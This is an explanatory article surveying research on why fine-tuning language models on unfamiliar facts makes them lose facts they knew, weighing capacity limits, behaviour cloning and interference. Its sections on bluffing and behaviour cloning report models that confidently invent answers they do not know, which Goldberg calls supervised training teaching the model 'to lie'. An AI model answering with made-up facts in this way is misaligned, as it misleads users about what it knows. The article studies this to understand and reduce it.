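# Why fine-tuning on new facts makes language models hallucinate: limited capacity, behaviour cloning or localised interference

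## What happens to old facts when a model is fine-tuned on new ones

Large language models learn facts from their training text, and developers can teach them more by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. As a model learns new facts this way, it starts to give wrong answers to some questions it used to answer correctly, about facts that the new examples never mention. For example, a model that used to answer that Milan is in Italy may answer that it is in Greece after long training on the locations of places that were new to it. Researchers count such errors as hallucinations, the usual term for fluent but false output from a language model.

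The side effect is puzzling because nothing in the new data contradicts the old facts. For example, the fact that an unfamiliar village is in Greece is not evidence about Milan. Researchers have offered three competing explanations, and judging between them requires defining some terms and describing the effect precisely.

### How a model holds and recalls a fact

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the model further on example questions paired with the answers it should give. SFT is usually meant mainly to teach the model how to respond, but the example answers also contain facts, some of which the model may not know.

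Both stages change the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. One of the smaller models below has about 1.5 billion of them. Training changes them in gradient steps. In each step, a program measures the error on a small batch of examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce that error, and moves every parameter slightly that way. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Different facts share parameters, so a step that teaches the model the location of one village can also change what it outputs about another.

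Experiments on this effect mostly use closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from its parameters, without consulting a document or search engine. To produce an answer, the model processes the text through a stack of attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, while feed-forward layers transform the contents of each position separately. Each position carries a hidden representation from layer to layer, which is a long list of numbers that encodes the result of the computation so far.

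Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise how attention and feed-forward layers work together to recall a fact. When a model is asked which country Bergamo is in, an early attention layer combines the parts of the name into a single representation at the name's last token. The feed-forward layers then work much like a database, taking in that representation and returning stored information about Bergamo. A late attention layer selects the country from this information and makes it available where the answer begins. The entity's representation therefore acts as a lookup key, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) call it the "key" in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

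To compare two hidden representations $u$ and $v$, researchers usually take their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the output end, the network produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit $z_i$ is a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. To measure how far one set of output probabilities $q$ departs from another set $p$, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$.

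### Forgetting is not bluffing

Kaplan and colleagues define a fine-tuning-induced hallucination as a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model answered correctly before. This is much narrower than the everyday sense of "hallucination", which mostly covers questions the model could never answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of everyday hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not retained one can only guess. From this they derive that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They compare the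 model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a point.

Bluffing of this kind happens with facts the model never learned, whereas the Milan error involves the loss of a fact it had learned. A count of wrong answers after fine-tuning includes both, so to detect a loss, an experimenter needs to know what the model could answer beforehand.

The definition doesn't distinguish between a fact that is gone from the parameters and one that has only become hard to recall. Kaplan and colleagues allow that some of these errors may reflect degraded recall rather than erasure. The definition also depends on the format of the test. The closed-book experiments score short answers against a correct one, so a fact the model can no longer produce shows up as a false statement. If the model could say "I don't know", it might do so for some of these facts instead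 of giving a false answer.

### SliCK: sorting facts by how well the model knows them

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), the founding experiment on the effect, also introduced the standard method for finding out what a model knows before fine-tuning. The method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), asks the model the same question many times, each time after a different handful of example questions and answers, so that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt. For each prompt, it records the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and some answers drawn at random from the model's output probabilities. It then uses these answers to place each fact in one of four categories.

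| Category | Rule | Example question and correct answer | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer correct under every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes, every time |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct under some prompts only | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Sometimes Punta Gorda, sometimes Belmopan |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, random draws sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Random draws include journalist |
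| Unknown | No correct answer by either route | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Texas and others |

"Unknown" here means that the model never produced the fact in a finite number of tries, so it may still hold some trace of it. More tries would slightly shift the boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown. Most of the later argument relies on the boundary between HighlyKnown and Unknown, which is much more reliable.

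### The founding experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family and EntityQuestions, a collection of simple questions about entities. Each question expresses a relation, such as a place's location or an organisation's founder. They chose 12 relations and built training sets of 6,142 examples each, varying only the share of Unknown facts. The remaining examples were Known, which covers the other three categories. The test questions covered different facts from the same relations.

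Facts like these are independent of one another. One district's capital doesn't help predict another's, so the model cannot work out the test answers from the training examples. If test accuracy falls, the model has become worse at using facts it learned before fine-tuning.

Training ran for up to 50 epochs, and the model fitted the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. Early stopping, a common practice, ends training at the epoch where accuracy on a separate development set peaks. At that point the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made little difference to test accuracy. When training continued to convergence, by which point the model had fitted nearly all the examples, test accuracy fell, and it fell further the larger the share of Unknown examples.

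A regression put numbers on this. It models test accuracy as

$$\text{Accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{kn}}\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}+\beta_{\text{unk}}\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ count the Known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. The estimates were +7.3 for fitted Known examples and −8.3 for fitted Unknown ones. So if the model fits Unknown examples amounting to a tenth of the training set, the regression predicts a loss of about 0.8 percentage points. An Unknown example that is in the data but that the model has not yet learned does not enter the sum at all.

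The regression alone cannot establish causation. Models fit more Unknown examples the longer they train, so prolonged training in general could explain the result. The comparison across training sets with different shares of Unknown facts is evidence against that explanation, and a later control run provides more direct evidence.

The size of the loss is easiest to see on HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had answered correctly under every SliCK prompt before fine-tuning. When the training set consisted entirely of Unknown facts, a few thousand of them and all unrelated to these questions, accuracy on the questions was 95.6% at early stopping and 55.8% at convergence.

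Gekhman and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on seven relations that did not occur in the training data. The pattern was the same but weaker, with coefficients of +3.2 for fitted Known examples and −3.0 for fitted Unknown ones. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these relations, compared with up to 14 on the trained ones. Training on where places are can therefore damage answers about who founded an organisation. Any explanation has to account for why some of the harm spreads well beyond the subject matter of the new facts while most of it stays close to that subject matter.

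### The replication of 2026

Kaplan and colleagues ran a simpler version of the experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an openly available model. They dropped the two middle categories and trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions. All the facts came from four relations: the country of a location, capitals, the language of a creative work, and a work's country of origin. They held out further HighlyKnown facts from the same relations, and accuracy on these held-out known facts measures forgetting. Without the middle categories, each accuracy measures one thing. Accuracy on the trained HighlyKnown facts measures whether the model has learned the question format, since it already had those facts, and accuracy on the Unknown facts measures how much new knowledge it has learned.

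In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the format, got nearly all of the trained Known facts right, and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out known facts. It then began to learn the Unknown facts, ending at about 95% of them, while held-out accuracy fell to 78%. Held-out accuracy levelled off once the model had finished learning the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a control without the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy stayed flat, finishing at 96%. Prolonged training without new facts therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the Unknown facts also made the training set smaller, so each epoch had fewer gradient steps. This is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap between the two runs, because the control's accuracy showed no downward trend and Gekhman and colleagues had already seen the effect with the size of the training set fixed.

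The loss was worse for facts that the model held less firmly. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts, none of which were in the training data, fell from about 0.64 to 0.43, while training on Known facts alone left it at about 0.60. WeaklyKnown facts did not follow this pattern. Accuracy on them started at only about 0.15 to 0.17, and ordinary training on the mixture hardly changed it, but training on HighlyKnown facts alone lowered it to 0.04 or 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts may tune the model to a way of retrieving facts that does not suit those it can barely recall. That explanation is a guess, but the result shows that a training set with no new facts can lower accuracy on weakly known facts even though it is harmless to well-known ones.

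Two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, behaved similarly. Their accuracy on held-out known facts ended at about 85 to 86% after training on the mixture and at 95 to 97% after training on Known facts alone. On MaybeKnown facts, Llama fell from about 0.63 to 0.45 and the larger Qwen from about 0.68 to 0.49. Both lost somewhat less on the held-out known facts than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

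### Does the effect depend on the set-up?

Both experiments share a possible weakness. In a collection of real questions, the Unknown facts tend to concern obscure entities and the HighlyKnown facts famous ones, so the two groups differ in more than whether the model knows them. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoid this by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them through additional pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. Half of the known people supplied training questions, and the other half were used only for testing. The known and unknown people therefore differ only in the model's exposure to them.

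Dang and colleagues first fine-tuned a baseline model on questions about known people only. They then replaced all the training questions about one attribute, such as university, with questions about unknown people. Accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by more than half relative to the baseline. Accuracy on the other attributes also fell, though by less, as did accuracy on a set of real-world questions from EntityQuestions. The drop was smaller for the other attributes than for the real-world questions, probably because the training data still contained known examples of those attributes. The main findings also held for other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

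They also replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones. When the rest of that attribute's known facts stayed in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as unknown facts became the majority. When the known facts were absent, even a small number of unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. The overall share of new facts is therefore a poor guide on its own, because a few hundred can be nearly harmless or very harmful depending on whether familiar facts of the same type accompany them.

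Zucchet and colleagues found something similar in much smaller networks, which they trained from scratch on invented biographies. Fine-tuning on new individuals quickly corrupted what the networks had stored about the old ones. The researchers trace the damage to associations held in the feed-forward layers.

The findings above concern short factual questions, but most fine-tuning uses long, free-form answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues studied long answers in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), using Qwen 3 4B. They broke the answers in an instruction-tuning dataset into individual claims, tested which claims the base model could recall, and built training sets in which it knew 100%, 50% or none of the retained factual claims. The sets had the same prompts and the same number of refusals. When the fine-tuned models wrote short biographies of real people, external evidence supported 51.8%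 of the claims after training on known claims only, compared with 39.5% after training on the half-and-half mix and 39.1% after training on unknown claims only.

This result shows that unknown facts in the training data make a model less accurate in open-ended writing, but it is weaker evidence of forgetting. Becker and colleagues did not check which facts the base model could state before training, so some of the false claims may be guesses about things it never knew. Part of the improvement also came from declining to answer, since the model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two declined 13 and 4. Kaplan and colleagues did measure accuracy before and after training, using ordinary instruction data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and accuracy on facts it had known well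 rose from 82% to 87% over three epochs, then fell to just under 80% by the fifth. These figures are rough because the test had only 229 questions, but accuracy rose and then fell as it did in the controlled experiment.

### What an explanation has to fit

Between them, the experiments leave a set of regularities that any account of the cause should reproduce:

- Old facts suffer when the model learns the new ones. Unknown examples that it has seen but not yet fitted do little harm, and the decline stops when the learning does.
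- Fine-tuning of the same kind on well-known facts leaves other well-known facts almost untouched.
- More unknown facts do more damage, but not in simple proportion, and familiar facts of the same type in the training data soften the blow.
- The harm is greatest for questions of the same type as the new facts. It still reaches other relations, at something like a third to a half of the strength in the 2024 experiment.
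- Facts that the model recalls under some prompts and not others are more vulnerable than facts it recalls under all of them. The barely reachable WeaklyKnown facts are an exception.
- The effect appears in several model families, from small research networks to models with tens of billions of parameters.

The capacity limitation hypothesis is that new facts displace old ones because the model's total storage is nearly full. The behaviour cloning hypothesis is that training a model on answers it does not know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. The localised interference hypothesis is that learning a new fact alters the recall of stored facts that have similar internal representations. These hypotheses are compatible, and all three effects could contribute to the same wrong answer about Milan.

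## The capacity hypothesis: new facts displace old ones because storage is full

A model has a fixed number of parameters, each with limited precision, so it can hold only so much. The capacity hypothesis starts from this limit and explains the lost facts as a shortage of room:

1. A model of a given size can store only a bounded amount of information.
2. Pretraining brings the model close to that bound.
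3. So when fine-tuning adds a new fact, the model has to lose something it had stored, and often that will be an old fact.

If the model runs out of total storage space, the subject of the new facts shouldn't matter. A thousand facts about Greek villages and a thousand facts about jazz records would do equal damage if they contained equal amounts of information, and the damage would affect all kinds of stored facts, from capitals to company founders. Kaplan and colleagues draw the same prediction from the hypothesis, that damage should be broad and grow with the number of facts stored.

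The capacity hypothesis fits some of the regularities in the previous section well, since unknown facts take up no room until the model has fitted them, and training on well-known facts adds nothing to store. It doesn't explain as well why the harm is concentrated on questions of the same type as the new facts. Because the hypothesis is about quantities, the best test is to work out how much a model can hold and how much of that the new facts need.

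### How researchers measure capacity

A fact that picks out one of $n$ equally likely possibilities contains $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so one country out of 200 is about 7.6 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year within a 500-year range, which is about 9 bits.

Researchers measure a model's capacity with invented data drawn at random, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a real training corpus contains. They can calculate the invented data's information content exactly, and the model can't work out one item from another. They train models on larger and larger amounts of it until the models stop storing more.

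Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a gender, all drawn at random, which comes to 47.6 bits per person without the name. To find out how many of these bits a trained model had stored, they looked at the probability it gave to the correct names and attributes. Their capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is

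$$R=\frac{N}{P}\left[\left(\log_2 N_0-\frac{p_1}{\ln 2}\right)+\left(\log_2 S_0-\frac{p_2}{\ln 2}\right)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the true names and the true attributes. If the model knows nothing about anyone's attributes, it spreads its probability over all $S_0$ combinations, $p_2$ equals $\ln S_0$, and the second term is zero. If it recalls every attribute with certainty, $p_2$ is zero and the term reaches its maximum of 47.6 bits per person.

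Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, none stored more than 2.3, and the shape of the network made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

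When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each fact 100 times, but most of this loss disappeared at 1,000 exposures. Web text also contains a lot of junk, so a real model probably stores fewer than 2 bits of facts per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. A compression program can use a model's probabilities to shorten a sequence, and the better the model has memorised the sequence, the shorter the compressed form. If a sequence shrinks from 704 bits to 200, the model has stored 504 bits of it. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at roughly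 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use the parameters.

Other measurements vary with the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of when networks move from memorising to generalising, gives about 0.8 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. *Linger and Lose* (2026), which applies a version of the Morris method to invented people, gives 2.5 to 3.3.

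Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, challenged the assumption behind all such constants, that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly, tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width. They attributed the earlier, less favourable results to short training and limited tuning.

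This changes the theory more than it changes the estimate of how much a model can store. In Basareh and colleagues' experiments, each entity had its own token, and so its own row in the embedding table, the part of the network that turns tokens into lists of numbers. That table made up 99% of the parameters in the largest model. When they counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. They did not test whether the exponential growth also occurs with a fixed vocabulary, which real language models have, and their largest dataset held only 49,920 facts.

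Tests of models in actual use also support the first premise. Li tested 93 openly available models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions graded by obscurity. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Later models did no better for their size than earlier ones, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. So the number of facts a model can store does seem to depend on its size, and better training methods have not yet changed that.

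### How much room do the new facts need?

Take a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the smaller Qwen model that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned. At 2 bits per parameter it can hold about 3 billion bits. Now suppose it has to learn the countries of a million invented places, each named by a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The random part has eight characters with 16 possibilities each, which makes 32 bits. The country, one of about 200, adds 7.6 bits. A million such facts therefore need at most

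$$10^6 \times (32 + 7.6) \approx 40 \text{ million bits},$$

or about 1.3% of the store.

The storage actually needed is probably lower. A model that only has to answer questions doesn't need to be able to list the identifiers, so the minimum is nearer to 7.6 bits per fact, or 0.25% of the store. The share also stays small under different assumptions about capacity per parameter. At 1 bit per parameter the million facts need at most 2.6% of the store, and at 3.6 bits they need 0.7%.

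If the store is full, even one new fact has to displace something, but the model needs to lose only about as many bits of old knowledge as it gains. In the experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, the model learned about 8,000 new facts. At 40 bits each, these take up 320,000 bits, roughly a ten-thousandth of the store. If they displaced old knowledge at random, about one held-out fact in 10,000 would disappear. But the observed gap between training with and without the new facts was 18 in 100.

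Even under more generous assumptions, the new facts would displace only a small share of the old ones. Real place names may contain more information than random identifiers, but at 100 bits per fact the new facts would still take up less than 0.03% of the store. If losing a single bit made an old fact useless, 320,000 lost bits could spoil 320,000 facts. But a store of 3 billion bits would hold 75 million facts of 40 bits each, so the loss would be about 0.4%.

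The capacity hypothesis has trouble explaining the results even if new facts displace only old facts of the same kind. If each new fact displaced one old fact, 8,000 new facts would cause an 18-point loss only if the pool of old facts numbered about 44,000, which is conceivable for the four relations in the experiment. But a million new facts about places would displace a pool that size many times over, whereas a million facts with random identifiers lowered the same model's accuracy on real places by at most about 4 points. To fit both results, the pool would have to consist of facts whose entities resemble the new ones, and the explanation would then be interference. Capacity and interference are related in an associative memory, where overlap between keys is part of what limits capacity, but the capacity hypothesis as stated is about the model's total storage.

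Gradient descent might destroy a hundred old facts for every new one it writes. But that loss would come from the way training writes new facts rather than from a lack of space, so it could also happen in a model with plenty of free room.

### Is a model like Qwen 2.5 full?

The second premise, that pretraining nearly fills the store, is quite plausible for small modern models, and the arithmetic doesn't affect it. There are plenty of facts to fill them. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorise the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, even with 100 passes through them. They also found that models store facts wastefully. A model that learned both "the operator of this company is X" and the reverse, "X operates this company", needed about as much room as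 for two unrelated facts.

Whether a model uses all its available room then depends on how long it trains. Researchers gauge this by the number of training tokens per parameter. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the pretraining corpus of Qwen 2.5 had 18 trillion tokens. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of it, that is about 12,000 tokens per parameter. The assumption is reasonable, because *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that the Qwen2 model of the same size trained on that generation's full corpus of 7 trillion tokens.

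The usual recommendation for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers go far beyond this with small models because these are cheap to run. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of the capacity hypothesis so far, treats a model at 17,000 tokens per parameter as saturated. The table compares the paper's two main models with the three that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned. The figure for Llama 3.1 is based on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

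| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Held-out accuracy lost to new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues, short pretraining | 6 million | 20 | not measured |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | about 1,900 | 11 to 12 points |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | about 2,600 | 11 to 12 points |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | about 12,000 | 18 points |
| Marek and colleagues, long pretraining | 6 million | 17,000 | not measured |

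Qwen 2.5-1.5B is much closer to the saturated model than to the other, so nobody can rule out that it was nearly full. It also lost more than the two larger models, as the hypothesis predicts. But larger models differ in other ways that could protect their facts. For example, their representations are longer, so entities can be further apart. Also, 8,000 facts are a tiny addition to any of the three models.

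A pretrained model can take in a lot of new information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) pretrained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned all of its parameters on random token sequences. It stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as Morris and colleagues measured in models with no earlier training. Tan and colleagues also tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. On Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a correction with 1.15 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model, stored about 2.3 million bits and was still improving when training stopped. Developers can add such a correction to the original weights without making the model larger.

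Tan and colleagues did not measure what the models lost when they learned the new data. The fully fine-tuned model probably lost a lot, because the new data alone took up about as much capacity as such a model has. Their experiment therefore shows that a model's capacity can still be used for new data after pretraining, but not how much of it was free.

### Telling a full model from one that merely forgets

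Forgetting alone is poor evidence that a model's storage is full. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one type of fact and then on another, the second type overwrote much of the first, but all three hypotheses allow for this. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model only for fitting the new examples, so a model may lose old knowledge even when it has ample room.

Marek and colleagues separate the two cases by adding such protection. They minimise

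$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p),$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the prediction error on the new data, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the output of a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and $p$ is the output of the model in training. They compute the KL term on text like that of the original training data, or on text that the frozen copy generates itself. Researchers call this replay. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises changes to the old outputs. If the model has room for both old and new, training can find parameters that satisfy both terms. If it doesn't, every gain on one term costs something on the other, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

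A toy example shows that a model can forget without running out of capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, it retained all four. The model was the same size in both runs, so it had enough capacity for all four tasks under ordinary training too.

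In the main experiment, they pretrained language models with 6 million parameters on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty. One model had seen 20 tokens per parameter and the other 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. The briefly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. With a weak penalty, the heavily trained model learned Spanish but got worse at English. A stronger penalty preserved its English but limited how much Spanish it learned, and changing $\lambda$ did not remove this trade-off.

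Two further comparisons also suggest that capacity was the limiting factor. Longer pretraining led to more forgetting when model size was fixed at 6 million parameters, and larger models forgot less when pretraining error was fixed. Under a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target error on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. These results are the best demonstrations that a shortage of capacity can cause forgetting.

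The same experiments show that limited capacity is often not the main cause of forgetting. In a separate series, Marek and colleagues pretrained models of various sizes on educational web text and fine-tuned them on mathematics. Larger models forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting far more than extra size did. The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters, also mattered. Among models that started with the same error on English and reached the same error on Spanish, those trained with smaller steps forgot less English. Limited capacity can't explain this difference, because the models were the same size and had learned Spanish equally well.

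These experiments are only indirect evidence about how a model like Qwen loses facts. A new language is a far bigger addition than a few thousand facts, and Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by prediction error on English text, which is weak evidence of whether any particular fact survived. They also inferred fullness from model size and pretraining error instead of measuring stored bits directly. Most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters. In their one test at the billion-parameter scale, they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, so that model evidently had enough room for the new skill.

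Kaplan and colleagues got a similar result for facts. With self-distillation, a related penalty, Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, but lost about 2 points of held-out accuracy instead of 15. A model with no room for 8,000 extra facts could have done this only by dropping something the test didn't cover, which is possible. Morris and colleagues found that when models trained on real text run out of capacity, they memorise less about individual passages and rely more on patterns that many passages share. A full model may therefore be able to lose incidental wording before it loses facts such as the location of Milan, which weakens the argument that full storage causes old facts to be lost.

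Capacity is most likely to be the main cause of forgetting when a small model has trained on an enormous corpus and the new material is large compared with the model's total storage. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a tenth of its storage is about 300 million bits, or 7.5 million facts at 40 bits each. A new language might take up that much space, but a fine-tuning set with a few thousand unfamiliar facts does not. If capacity is the cause, forgetting should persist even when training penalises the model for losing old knowledge, whatever penalty and learning rate the developers choose.

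## The behaviour-cloning hypothesis: the model learns to answer without knowing

According to the behaviour-cloning hypothesis, fine-tuning a model on answers that contain facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer without knowledge, and it may then do the same with other questions. A few thousand examples are more than enough to teach a way of responding, so the hypothesis doesn't require the new facts to take up much of the model's capacity.

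The argument comes from a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at Berkeley in 2023. Goldberg (2023) wrote it out at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Both wanted to explain why chatbots need reinforcement learning on top of SFT, not why models forget. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each.

### The argument

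The first premise is that a model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman pictured the model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and produces answers. He thought models can estimate whether they know something, at least for simple questions.

The training answers reflect what their author knows rather than what the model knows. An annotator who writes "Solo" as the name of a film doesn't know whether the model has learned about that film. Having a stronger model write the answers doesn't help, because it knows different things from the model being trained. So any large set of factual examples will include some that the model could not have answered.

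SFT rewards the model for reproducing each answer, whether or not the internal sign indicates that the model knows it. Goldberg argues that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". When the model doesn't know an answer, it may memorise that particular question and answer, which he regards as harmless but not very useful, since SFT aims to improve answers to new questions. Or it may generalise, in which case it learns to make something up.

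The hypothesis depends most on the last premise, that the habit generalises. A reader who commented on Goldberg's note objected that Schulman's picture treats the graph as fixed during fine-tuning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes all the parameters, including those that store facts. If the objection is right, an unknown example can teach the habit only until the model has learned the fact, because once it knows that the film is called *Solo*, further training on that example no longer rewards answering in ignorance.

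### One question, two training answers

Schulman's example shows how the training answer matters. Suppose the model has never learned the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and its fine-tuning data includes a question asking for it.

If the answer is "Solo", each gradient step raises the probability of that word after that question. The step may store the fact, and it may also strengthen anything else that makes the word more likely, such as a tendency to give a short title or to reuse a name from the question. Other unknown films in the data have other titles, so no single title fits them all. But in every example a confident title follows a question about a film, and a model can learn this pattern without learning any of the facts.

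If the answer is "I don't know", the model learns nothing about the film. But all the unknown questions now have the same answer, so one simple rule fits them: say "I don't know" when recall produces nothing. The model can apply this rule to questions it has never seen if it has an internal sign that recall has failed.

The rule works only if the annotator has correctly judged what the model knows. If the model did know the film, the same "I don't know" would teach it to withhold an answer it had. Goldberg points out that this can happen when developers train one model to copy the refusals of another.

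### Wrong answers that mirror the training answers

The main early evidence comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model learns an intelligent "blind guess" for the fine-tuning questions it cannot answer, and falls back on the same guess when it meets an unfamiliar question later. In symbols, the guess is

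$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The distribution $P$ doesn't depend on the question. It is the single response that does best on average across all the unfamiliar examples.

The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the training answer, so a model that doesn't know the answers minimises its average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency. For example, if half the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C, splitting the probability equally between B and C gives an average loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, compared with $\ln 4\approx1.39$ for splitting it equally among all four letters. A model can reduce its loss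 this way without learning anything about the individual questions.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B. They measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model, changed only the answers in the unfamiliar training examples, and tested the fine-tuned models on new questions from the same source.

One set of experiments fine-tuned two models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, the same was true of the familiar questions, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

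The other set used TriviaQA, which asks for short answers to trivia questions. A model trained on only the true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, increasingly said "I don't know" instead. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned without regard to familiarity, and its responses did not vary with the familiarity of the question. The second model therefore learned when to abstain from which questions were paired with "I don't know", not from how many were. Its success on new questions is also good evidence for Schulman's first premise, since a model with no usable signal of what it doesn't know could not have learned when to abstain.

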